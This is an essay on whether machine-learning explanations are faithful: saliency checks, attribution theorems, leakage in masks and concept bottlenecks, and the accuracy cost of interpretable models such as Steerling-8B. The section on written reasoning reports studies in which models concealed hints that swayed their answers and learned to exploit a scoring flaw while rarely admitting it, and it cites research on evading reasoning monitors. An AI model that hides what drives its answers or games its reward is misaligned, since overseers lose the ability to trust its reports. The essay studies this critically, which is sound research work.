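Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more direct test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a saliency map explains what an image network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They did this in two ways:

1. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down.
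2. They trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise.

When the upper layers were randomized, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, produced nearly the same maps as before. Its maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without any information about the network's task.

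Passing this test shows little, since a method that draws random dots would pass. Binder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that failing it is also weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and units with large values in those lower layers are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. Even a perfect explanation should therefore keep some resemblance to the one produced before randomisation. The test is good for catching methods that barely react to the network, but it shouldn't be used to rank the rest.

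The same worry has returned with language models. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which random baselines did as well as fully trained sparse autoencoders on two common tests. One checks whether a few latents are enough to detect a property of the text, and the other checks whether editing latents changes the model's output as intended. If a random baseline does equally well, a good score on these tests can't show that the trained autoencoder has found the units the model computes with. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also produced different sets of latents.

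Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values, have a similar weakness. TCAV uses one to find the direction for "striped". Even if a probe detects stripes perfectly, this shows only that information about stripes is present, not that the network uses it. Probes can also recover information from randomised representations. TCAV therefore also tests the direction's effect on the output.

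### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider someone who sees only an explanation's numbers and wants to infer how the model behaves near one input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The explanation is complete, meaning that its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output.
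- It is linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to bend near the input without changing the explanation. Most neural networks are.

Under these assumptions, the reader can sometimes do no better than guess. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the first two assumptions. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one.

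A single feature is enough to see the problem. Let $x$ be a student's study time, scaled so that the baseline student has $x = 0$ and our student has $x = 1$. One model's score is $x$ and another's is $3x - 2x^2$. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for our student, so any complete explanation must give study time a credit of 1 in both models. Now suppose the student studies slightly less, with $x = 0.9$. The first model's score falls to 0.90, and the second's rises to 1.08. A reader who takes a credit of 1 to mean "less study would lower the score" is right about one model and wrong about the other. (With several features, completeness alone isn't enough, and the proof also uses linearity.)

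The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, the properties that make these methods look principled, can't prevent SHAP from misleading people. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads them about most of the networks they actually train. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which would distinguish the two models here because they are 1 and −1. But gradients only describe very small changes. The second model's gradient suggests that less study raises the score, yet reducing $x$ to 0.4 lowers the score to 0.88.

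Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what you want to know about the model and then testing that directly. A teacher who wonders how better quiz results would change the network's prediction for a student can raise the quiz results in that student's data and run the network again. This works for any model, provided it can sensibly handle the altered data.

Madsen and colleagues build a definition of faithfulness around these two points. An explanation is faithful for a given kind of change if its numbers predict the effect of the change to within some tolerance (agreement), and if training prepared the model for the changed inputs (validity). For agreement, they require

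$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the output, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the explanation implies, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. By this definition, nobody can call an explanation faithful without saying what changes it is supposed to predict. They don't claim that post-hoc methods must fail, only that ordinary training gives no guarantee that they succeed.

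### When a good fidelity score misleads

A surrogate can imitate a network closely and still lose the accuracy that makes the network useful. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models of medical insurance costs using $R^2$, the share of variance a model accounts for. The network reaches 0.87 on the true costs, and an ordinary linear model reaches 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network reaches 0.92 on the network's predictions but only 0.67 on the true costs. Someone who wanted a simple account of what drives the costs would therefore have done better to fit a linear model to them directly.

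The size of that gap is suspicious, though. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate's extra error of 0.11 must come from a part of the network's own error that a weighted sum of the features could predict. The network's total error is only 0.13, so a simple linear correction would have raised the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. Some of the gap probably comes from how the models were fitted or how the data were split.

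Eshbaugh's other experiment, on California house prices, is easier to accept. The surrogate imitates the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas, with a fidelity score ($R^2$) of about 0.65 in both. But it predicts prices worse than the network does in middle-income areas, where the network was trained, and better in high-income areas. This reversal can't be seen in the fidelity score. It doesn't make the surrogate unfaithful, because the surrogate was only supposed to describe the network, but it does show the risk of reading such descriptions as facts about the world.

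Post-hoc methods can also be improved. The penalty that Bhusal and colleagues use to keep their concept explanations faithful is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between the classifier's probabilities with and without the concept mixture. A known inequality then says that the differences in the class probabilities add up to at most

$$\sqrt{2 \times \text{divergence}}$$

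With a divergence of 0.005, the limit is 0.1. The divergence is measured after the concepts are fitted, so the limit isn't guaranteed in advance, and it applies to the classifier's outputs, not its reasons. Still, it is a checkable guarantee for an explanation added afterwards.

### How a true explanation can say nothing

A built-in feature mask can't be wrong about which features the predictor received. But somebody has to ask how the selector chose them.

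Suppose the signal-processing course records subtitle size and player volume, two features that have nothing to do with passing. The selector receives all the features, including quiz results and regularity of study, and has learned to predict very accurately who will pass. It keeps only the subtitle size for students it predicts will pass, and only the player volume for those it predicts will fail.

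| | Student who will pass | Student who will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Features the selector receives | All | All |
| Feature the mask keeps | Subtitle size | Player volume |
| Predictor's rule | Subtitle size is filled in, so predict "pass" | Player volume is filled in, so predict "fail" |
| Explanation | "The model used only the subtitle size" | "The model used only the player volume" |

The predictor is always right, and each explanation has one feature, so performance and sparsity are perfect. The explanation is also true. It gets the best possible score of 0 on the removal test for sufficiency, because the predictor works from the cited feature alone. Yet the prediction doesn't depend on whether the subtitles are large or small. It depends on which feature the selector passed on, and the explanation leaves out how the selector used the quiz results to choose that feature.

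Changing the subtitle size in the student's data has no effect. Making the quiz results much worse, however, causes the selector to switch to the player volume and the prediction to become "fail", even though the explanation left quiz results out. By Madsen and colleagues' definition, the mask agrees perfectly with changes to the predictor's input but poorly with changes to the student's data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want an explanation to match the network's computation step by step, but the mask shows one step exactly and omits the selector's choice, which determined the answer.

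This kind of code can arise without anyone intending it, because training rewards correct predictions and short masks, and the code achieves both. A mask that keeps four of 45 features can take 148,995 different forms, enough to encode about 17 yes/no answers, while passing or failing takes only one. A stronger penalty on mask length may even increase leakage, because fewer features leave the predictor with less real evidence. Training will rarely find a code as pure as the one in the table. More likely, it will produce a mask of sensible features, where the choice of features gives the predictor a little information that their values don't.

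Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that selectors and predictors trained together can encode the prediction in the mask. Their check, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the features, which has therefore never learned the code. Given only a subtitle size, this predictor has no information about the student, so it falls back on the overall pass rate of 23.1% and predicts failure for everybody. Balanced accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which shows that the original accuracy came from the code.

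Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with Their Social Attribution* (2021) that highlighted passages can mislead because readers take them to be the evidence that led to the decision. If the selector has in effect already made the decision and then picks words to convey it, the highlight correctly shows what the predictor read, but readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), Zheng, Booth and colleagues also dispute that an extract explains a prediction merely because the predictor saw nothing else.

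Group routing can also produce unfaithful explanations. Suppose the expert for regularity of study outputs a 95% probability of failing for every student, and the expert for video watching always outputs 5%. If the selector gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction is 86%. By varying the weights, the selector can produce any probability between 5% and 95%, so the experts contribute no information about the student. The teacher would still read that regularity of study had 90% of the weight. An engineer could easily detect this by checking whether each expert's output varies from student to student.

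### Leakage through concept scores

The scores in a concept bottleneck model can carry information about things other than the named concepts. Suppose that, among students who study regularly, the network scores the concept "studies regularly" at 0.91 for those who have taken a mathematics course before and 0.93 for those who haven't. A teacher would take both scores to mean that the student studies regularly. But if the model computes the log-odds of failing as $200r - 184$, where $r$ is the score, it predicts a 12% probability of failing for a student in the first group and 88% for one in the second. The difference comes from previous mathematics, which the explanation doesn't mention.

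Leakage also spoils the main attraction of these models, which is that people can correct them. If the teacher raises the first student's score from 0.91 to 1 because the student does study every day, the log-odds of failing rise from −2 to 16, and the predicted probability of failing becomes almost 1.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, and found that the obvious countermeasures didn't fully prevent it. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 stops the leakage in the example, but it also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether a student studies regularly. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace much of the problem to concept lists that leave out something the label depends on. One of their remedies gives the missing information a separate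 channel, so that the model doesn't have to encode it in the scores for the named concepts.

Madsen and colleagues do something similar in their language model. They split the score $\ell_y$ for each possible output token $y$ into

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that belongs to no concept. The sum is exact, and reporting the remainder tells the reader how much the concepts leave out. It can't tell the reader whether the names are right. Their own example is a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the output is numerically correct, but "sports" is only part of what it stands for. They call the first property causal faithfulness and the second semantic faithfulness, and "faithful by construction" usually refers only to the first.

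### InterpretCC's test on artificial data

Swamy and colleagues compare built-in and post-hoc explanations on an artificial dataset of 5,000 examples with 20 features, where they know which features influence each label. One of their scores is the feature agreement between an explanation's top five features and the true top five. The results for the main methods are:

| Explanation | Type | Feature agreement (%) | Faithfulness to the model |
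|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretCC feature gating | Built in | 87.99 ± 16.00 | "always 100" |
| InterpretCC group routing | Built in | 76.00 ± 23.32 | "always 100" |
| Neural additive model | Built in | 76.00 ± 14.97 | "always 100" |
| Integrated Gradients | Post-hoc | 91.99 ± 16.00 | ≤ 100 |
| LIME | Post-hoc | 64.00 ± 14.97 | ≤ 100 |
| SHAP | Post-hoc | 52.00 ± 20.39 | ≤ 100 |

Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, has the best score, but its confidence interval overlaps with that of feature gating. The percentage of features shared by two top fives is always a multiple of 20%, and all the averages and standard deviations in the table match what five such scores would give. If Swamy and colleagues calculated them that way, Integrated Gradients found 23 of 25 features and feature gating found 22. On another score, which measures how close an explanation is to the true pattern in the data,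 feature gating leads by 94.84 to 87.28, again with overlapping intervals.

Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all explained the same type of ordinary network, so the range from 52% to 92% is another case of explainers giving different results. The scores can't show which explainer described the network best, because they measure how well the explanations match the data. If the network had relied on a wrong feature, an explainer that faithfully identified that feature would have scored lower.

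The "always 100" entries follow from the design and aren't measurements, so the network that used subtitle size and player volume would also get 100. That network would do very badly on feature agreement, so feature gating's score of 88% is some evidence that it wasn't relying on a code made of irrelevant features here. A code made of relevant features could still get a high score.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations could mislead people when a concept introduces an unintended correlation (they cite Zheng and colleagues, and Jacovi and Goldberg). They suggest using the explanations to audit the model in such cases, with people stepping in when something looks wrong.

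Their answer works for crude leakage, because a teacher who reads that a prediction relied on subtitle size will complain. But if the selector picks regularity of study for students it predicts will fail and video watching for those it predicts will pass, every explanation looks sensible and nobody has a reason to step in. An auditor would have to compare masks across many students or examine the selector, which Swamy and colleagues deliberately left unexplained.

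### How to make leakage harder

One remedy, used by Jethani and colleagues in a method called REAL-X, is to train the predictor on random masks from the start. The predictor learns how each subset of features actually relates to the label, so the selector can only help it by sending useful evidence. In the course example, sending the subtitle size would no longer help. However, the predictor has to handle a huge number of possible subsets instead of specialising in the few that the selector would send.

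Madsen and colleagues use the same idea for text. They train their language model to fill in randomly hidden words, so it learns to handle missing words. Removing a word to measure its importance then no longer gives the model an unfamiliar input, which avoids one of the weaknesses of the removal tests.

Random masks don't stop a selector from choosing one-sided evidence. Suppose a student has excellent quiz results but irregular study habits. The selector uses both to predict that the student will probably fail, but passes on only the study habits. A predictor that relies only on those habits will correctly estimate that such students usually fail. The teacher never sees the quiz results, although the selector used them. In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (2024), Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath prove that several existing checks, including EVAL-X, don't always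 rank leaking explanations below non-leaking ones, and they propose a stricter score that does.

Training the parts separately, as FRESH does, prevents the selector from adapting to the predictor, but the predictor can still adapt to the selector. For example, if the selected passages happen to come from the end of negative reviews and the beginning of positive ones, the predictor can learn to classify a review by whether the passage looks like an ending.

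A readable selector would address the problem more directly. If it were a small decision tree, the explanation for the first student could be "quiz results are high and study is regular, so the model used the subtitle size". Readers would easily see that this reasoning is absurd and which features really mattered. However, Swamy and colleagues expect that the explanation would be longer and the predictions perhaps less accurate.

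Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, in which the model first predicts, then selects evidence for its prediction, and then checks that the evidence alone leads to the same prediction. This order at least makes explicit that the decision came first.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A consideration can affect the answer without appearing in these steps, much as the quiz results did in the course example. The steps resemble a built-in explanation because the model uses them as input when it produces the answer, but the answer also depends on the original question and on computation inside the network that never appears as text.

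In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic measured how often models mention a hint that changed their answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. They also trained a model in environments where it could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw in almost every case, but in most of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

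*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, reports much lower rates in tests without hints. The researchers asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

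The figures of 25% and 0.04% for the same model are compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where they knew that something had influenced the answer, and measured how often the model mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions in responses to ordinary questions, so a model that always relied on the same unstated cue without contradicting itself would have passed. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before, which are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

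Written reasoning is probably more informative when a model needs it to do the task, as Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may only justify its answer. But if a task requires more steps than the network can do internally, the model has to do some of the work in the text, where a person or another model can read it.

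Madsen and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training still doesn't tie the text to the computation that produces the answer. Researchers can test how closely the two are linked in a given case by changing the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and rarely on others.

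## How much performance does interpretability cost?

Some remedies for unfaithful explanations, such as random masks and readable selectors, may make a network less accurate. People who disagree about how much accuracy interpretability costs often have different comparisons in mind:

- Does the best readable model for a dataset predict as well as the best black box? A university choosing a model for its course needs to know this.
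- Does a given network predict worse when engineers add an interpretability constraint to it? This isolates the effect of the constraint, but the network may be a poor one to begin with.
- Does the difference grow as models get larger? This matters most for language models, where a cost that looks small in an experiment could become large in a product.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a gated network could score eight points higher than the ordinary network it came from and still score lower than a black box that nobody tested.

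### Readable models and black boxes on tabular data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They trained seven kinds of generalized additive model and seven commonly used models, including black boxes such as boosted trees, on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is the result we would expect if Rudin is right about large Rashomon sets. There could still be a gap on a particular dataset, so the university would have to compare models on its own data.

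*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable and black-box models in two public-policy settings and didn't find a direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability either. But it covers only two settings, and its result depends partly on how well people understood the models, which is separate from accuracy.

The largest of these studies, by Billa and colleagues, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for binary classification (predicting a yes/no label). It included no black boxes, so its results show how interpretable models compare with each other, but not how much performance is lost by choosing one over a black box.

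Billa and colleagues' results show how easily someone could misjudge the performance cost of interpretability. In regression, explainable boosting machines performed best, and a few properties of a dataset, such as how linear it is, predicted fairly well which method would do best. In classification, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method) did badly, but the other methods had no stable ranking. Billa and colleagues also trained a model to predict how hard each dataset would be. It explained 64% of the variation in difficulty between regression datasets but only 28% between classification datasets.

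Nobody can say in advance which readable model will suit a classification problem such as predicting whether a student will pass. If a researcher compares a black box with a single decision tree and finds a four-point gap in performance, some of that gap may come from choosing the wrong readable model. The fair approach is to try several readable models and choose between them using data kept out of the final test.

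Some comparisons between readable models also show how much performance drops when the models are made simpler. Lasso regression, which removes features from a weighted sum, used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression and predicted about as well. The GOSDT algorithm, which searches over whole trees as CORELS does over rule lists, produced trees that had far fewer nodes than conventional trees and predicted only slightly worse. They took about a hundred times as long to train, which hardly matters for a course that needs a new model once a year.

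Billa and colleagues repeated their tests with training and test data that deliberately differed, for instance in the share of positive cases. In regression, the best methods mostly remained the best, but decision trees and polynomial models did worse relative to the others, while lasso did comparatively well. The course network will also face a new group of students each year, so its score on a random tenth of last year's students may not be the best guide to how much performance a simpler model would lose.

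None of these studies covers current tabular foundation models, which are large networks that train on huge numbers of artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table without retraining. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model, TabPFN, outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Kruschel and colleagues had posted their results a few months earlier, in September 2024.

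Most of the datasets where people recommend readable models are about this size, so the best black box may now be better than the one Kruschel and colleagues tested. It is hard to tell how much better from the headline result, because its scores are rescaled so that the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1, and a large difference on that scale can be a small difference in accuracy. The finding of "no strict trade-off" is well supported for the black boxes of 2024, but testing whether it holds for foundation models would require comparing them with additive models on the same data.

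### InterpretCC against ordinary networks

Swamy and colleagues test how constraints affect performance by comparing InterpretCC, which predicts from a few features or groups of features, with an ordinary network on eight datasets. They train each model three times from different random starting points. The table gives average balanced accuracy for the course datasets and average plain accuracy for the rest.

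| Dataset | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-processing course | 82.81 | 90.75 | 84.90 |
| Course "Geo" | 72.96 | 71.92 | 81.58 |
| Course "HWTS" | 73.93 | 82.89 | 78.34 |
| Course "VA" | 74.90 | 77.80 | 72.08 |
| Breast cancer | 89.70 | 78.19 | 94.85 |
| News articles | 89.93 | 85.72 | 90.35 |
| Film reviews | 91.12 | 88.21 | 91.75 |
| Artificial data | 86.67 | 89.51 | 89.47 |

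Feature gating outperforms the ordinary network on four of the eight datasets and scores 0.4 points higher on average, while group routing outperforms it on seven and scores 2.7 points higher on average. Swamy and colleagues conclude that InterpretCC "does not compromise on performance". The table shows no large, consistent loss of performance, but several of the individual results are weaker than they look.

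On the breast cancer dataset, the two versions of InterpretCC are more than 16 points apart. The test split is 10% of the 569 patients, or about 57 people, so each patient accounts for about 1.75 points. Group routing's lead of 5.15 points over the ordinary network amounts to three patients, and feature gating's deficit of 11.51 points amounts to six or seven. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the random choice of 57 patients alone gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If all three runs used the same 57 patients, repeating the runs did not reduce that margin.

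The ordinary network is also surprisingly bad at this task. Swamy and colleagues took its design from Agarap's *On Breast Cancer Detection* (2018), which reported a test accuracy of about 99% for such a network on the same data. All six methods in that study exceeded 90%, including simple linear ones. Group routing's 94.85% is better than a weak baseline but worse than this older result for a plain network, though the two studies split the data differently.

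On the courses, the group-routing column shows the best of the three ways of grouping features for each course (by research paper, by learning dimension, or by GPT-4). Picking a winner after seeing the scores favours whichever grouping got lucky. The averages over the four courses show how much this matters:

| Model | Average over four courses | Difference from the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
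| Ordinary network | 76.2 | |
| Grouped by research paper | 75.1 | −1.1 |
| Grouped by learning dimension | 77.1 | +0.9 |
| Grouped by GPT-4 | 78.0 | +1.9 |
| Best grouping for each course | 79.2 | +3.1 |

These figures are averages of the reported course scores. The paper's own averages for the ordinary network and the first two groupings are half a point higher than those scores imply. A university that chose one grouping beforehand could expect a difference between −1.1 and +1.9 points, which is close to no difference.

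Feature gating's lead of 7.94 points on the signal-processing course is more impressive, because the test split had about 401 students and feature gating needs no grouping. But Swamy and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.01 for its three scores, which is hard to believe. About 93 of the 401 students passed, so getting one more failing student right raises balanced accuracy by 0.16 points, and getting one more passing student right raises it by 0.54. Three separately trained networks would have had to make almost exactly the same numbers of mistakes. The standard deviations for the other three courses are just as small. Perhaps these figures are fractions, in which case 0.01 means one point.

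The difference matters because Swamy and colleagues treat two models as comparable when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With three runs, the usual interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. For the ordinary network on this course, that is 76.3 to 89.3. Feature gating's interval would be 88.3 to 93.2 if its standard deviation were one point, so the two would overlap and the result would count as "comparable". (A lead of eight points would still probably be more than an accident of the starting points.)

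The same rule makes "comparable" easy to achieve. On the course "VA", the ordinary network scored 74.90 with a standard deviation of 5.28, so its interval runs from about 62 to 88. A model that consistently scored 65 would count as comparable. InterpretCC matches or beats the ordinary network in 15 of 16 comparisons by this standard, but with three runs each, many of those comparisons couldn't have detected a loss of five points.

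An ordinary network receives every feature and can learn to ignore the useless ones, so in principle it can do whatever the masked network's predictor does. If the masked network predicts better, the ordinary one has probably fitted noise in a small dataset. Swamy and colleagues suggest that using few features reduces noise, but engineers could also get that benefit by penalising large weights. The baselines are small by current standards, too. For text, the ordinary model is a single DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019. Group routing uses ten of them as experts and gains less than a point on both text datasets.

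Comparison with the other interpretable networks in the study shows that the type of constraint makes a big difference to performance. On the six datasets without text, neural additive models average 1.6 points less than the ordinary network. Self-explaining networks average 2.3 points less with learned concepts and 7.4 points less with individual features. On the same datasets, feature gating averages 1.7 points more than the ordinary network, and group routing 3.4 points more. The figures for the rival designs come from researchers promoting their own, who may have put more effort into it, but that is unlikely to explain all of a seven-point loss.

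### How Guide Labs builds concepts into a language model

Madsen and colleagues take up both the effect of a constraint and the effect of scale. Steerling-8B, the language model from their company Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters and fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. An ordinary language model computes a long list of internal values, $h$, and turns it into a score for each possible token with one last linear step. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before that step, which rewrites $h$ as

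$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The module works like this:

1. One small network estimates how strongly each of about 33,000 named concepts is present, such as a subject or a tone. Each concept has its own learned direction, and $\hat k$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the estimates.
2. A second small network does the same for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns by itself. Their sum is $\hat u$.
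3. The remainder $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ is whatever the concepts have missed.
4. The last linear step receives only $\bar h$, which is why each token's score splits exactly into contributions from both kinds of concept and the remainder.

To train the named concepts, the company built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text, in chunks of a few sentences. Training penalises the model when it misses a labelled concept or when an unnamed concept duplicates a labelled one.

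Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the formula gives $\bar h = h$, so when the remainder is included, the three parts add up to what the network had already computed. The module therefore doesn't limit what the finished model can express, and it would be surprising if it reduced performance much. The constraint acts during training, when the correct concepts sometimes replace the predicted ones and part of the remainder is randomly blanked out, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

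Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder permanently, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. In these smaller tests, on models with about a billion parameters, capability dropped enough that they kept the remainder. This is probably the paper's most informative result on how much capability is lost by requiring a complete explanation, because it compares a model that can bypass its concepts with one that can't.

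In the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B, 89% of the total size of the contributions comes from concepts. But this figure includes the unnamed ones. Suppose the score for the token "lawsuit" is 3.6. In both of these cases the concepts account for 89% of it:

| | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Share from all concepts | Share from named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 89% | 56% |
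| Case 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 89% | 6% |

A reader would learn a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second. The measure also ignores the signs of the contributions. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the remainder 1, the share from concepts is 90%, although the remainder is half of the final score of 2.

Each token uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so the full explanation of one token can have 160 entries plus a remainder. Everything before the module is still an ordinary deep network. Like InterpretCC's selector, this network determines which concepts are active, but the selection itself is unexplained.

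### Does the cost grow with scale?

To see how the cost changes, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of training compute. They did this for ordinary left-to-right models and for models that fill in hidden tokens. At each level of compute they tried several model sizes and found the one with the lowest loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct tokens. They then fitted a curve to these best losses:

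$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and a more negative $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster as compute increases.

| Model | $\alpha$ without concepts | $\alpha$ with concepts | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Filling in hidden tokens | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

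They summarise this as a "small, fixed per-backbone offset" and "not a scaling tax". The offset is in the exponent, so the performance gap between the interpretable and ordinary models is not constant, though the summary could easily be read that way. Taken literally, the curves imply that the interpretable models start out worse but eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either. Every model uses the same list of concepts, so the concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest interpretable models are therefore unusually bad for their size, which makes the later improvement look steeper. This falling share is a good reason to expect the relative loss in performance to shrink at first, but it doesn't show what happens once the module is a negligible part of the model and only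 the pressure to use concepts still lowers performance.

A second type of curve includes a floor that the loss would approach with unlimited compute and data. For left-to-right models, the estimated floor is 1.86 without concepts (90% interval 1.52 to 1.93) and 1.19 with them (0.49 to 1.59). Naming concepts is unlikely to lower the best achievable loss by a third, and the fits don't determine the floor well enough to show which kind of model would eventually reach the lower loss.

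This second curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is quite a good prediction from much smaller models, though the higher loss means that Steerling-8B gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than predicted. This comparison tests only whether interpretable models scale predictably. To measure how much the concept module reduces performance at this size, someone would need to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without it. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other organisations' models.

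They also report that the models become more interpretable with scale, as larger models detect the labelled concepts better and send more of each prediction through the concept module. Training directly rewards both, so it isn't very surprising that more training improves them. Better evidence is that the named concepts increasingly favour tokens that fit their names, although no training penalty targets this. However, after instruction tuning, the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes it harder to tell what each contributes.

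### Steerling-8B and its peers

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Across seven benchmarks, from common-sense questions to mathematics, it averages 51.6 and the six other models average 57.8, a gap of about six points, or 11%.

This percentage makes the gap look smaller than it is, because five of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice. Someone who guessed at random on those and got nothing right in mathematics would average about 25. Measured from there, Steerling-8B is 19% behind. The average also combines two older models that it beats with four that are well ahead:

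| Model | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, LLaMA2 7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, only a tenth more than Steerling-8B's $7.6 \times 10^{22}$. LLaDA 8B was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and used about one and a half times as much compute as Steerling-8B. It is the most similar model to Steerling-8B in the table, since it also learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it scores ten points higher.

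The concept module may not be responsible for the whole ten-point gap. LLaDA's lead comes from mathematics, general knowledge and one common-sense test, while Steerling-8B is ahead on science questions and on reasoning about everyday objects. Madsen and colleagues say that their training data contained too little mathematics and code, and that for much of the training they hid too many tokens at once, which damaged the model's general knowledge. A later stage of training repaired part of this. Only a comparison with a matched model without concepts could show how much of the gap such mistakes explain.

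The gap is wider after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, 26% below the 45.4 average of the five tuned models in the comparison. LLaDA, one of the five, scores 54.7. Some of the other models may have been tuned more carefully, but people use the tuned versions, so this comparison is more relevant to anyone choosing a model.

In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues changed only whether training included extra phases that teach the model to respond when someone strengthens a concept by hand. Each short training run used 10 billion tokens. The average over five benchmarks was 52.0 without these phases and 51.9 with them, so adding them barely reduced performance. Both models already had the concept module, so this comparison doesn't measure the module's own effect on performance.

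Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results and produced the main evidence for them, including the concept labels and the interpretability scores. The rival models' scores come mostly from their developers' reports, whose test conditions may differ. Guide Labs has released the base and tuned models, so outside researchers can rerun the benchmarks and check the explanations, but the scaling study would be much more expensive to repeat.

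### Making more of the network readable

Steerling-8B's exact explanation covers only the last step of its computation. Results from other research suggest that making a language model's internal computation easier to understand can reduce performance far more.

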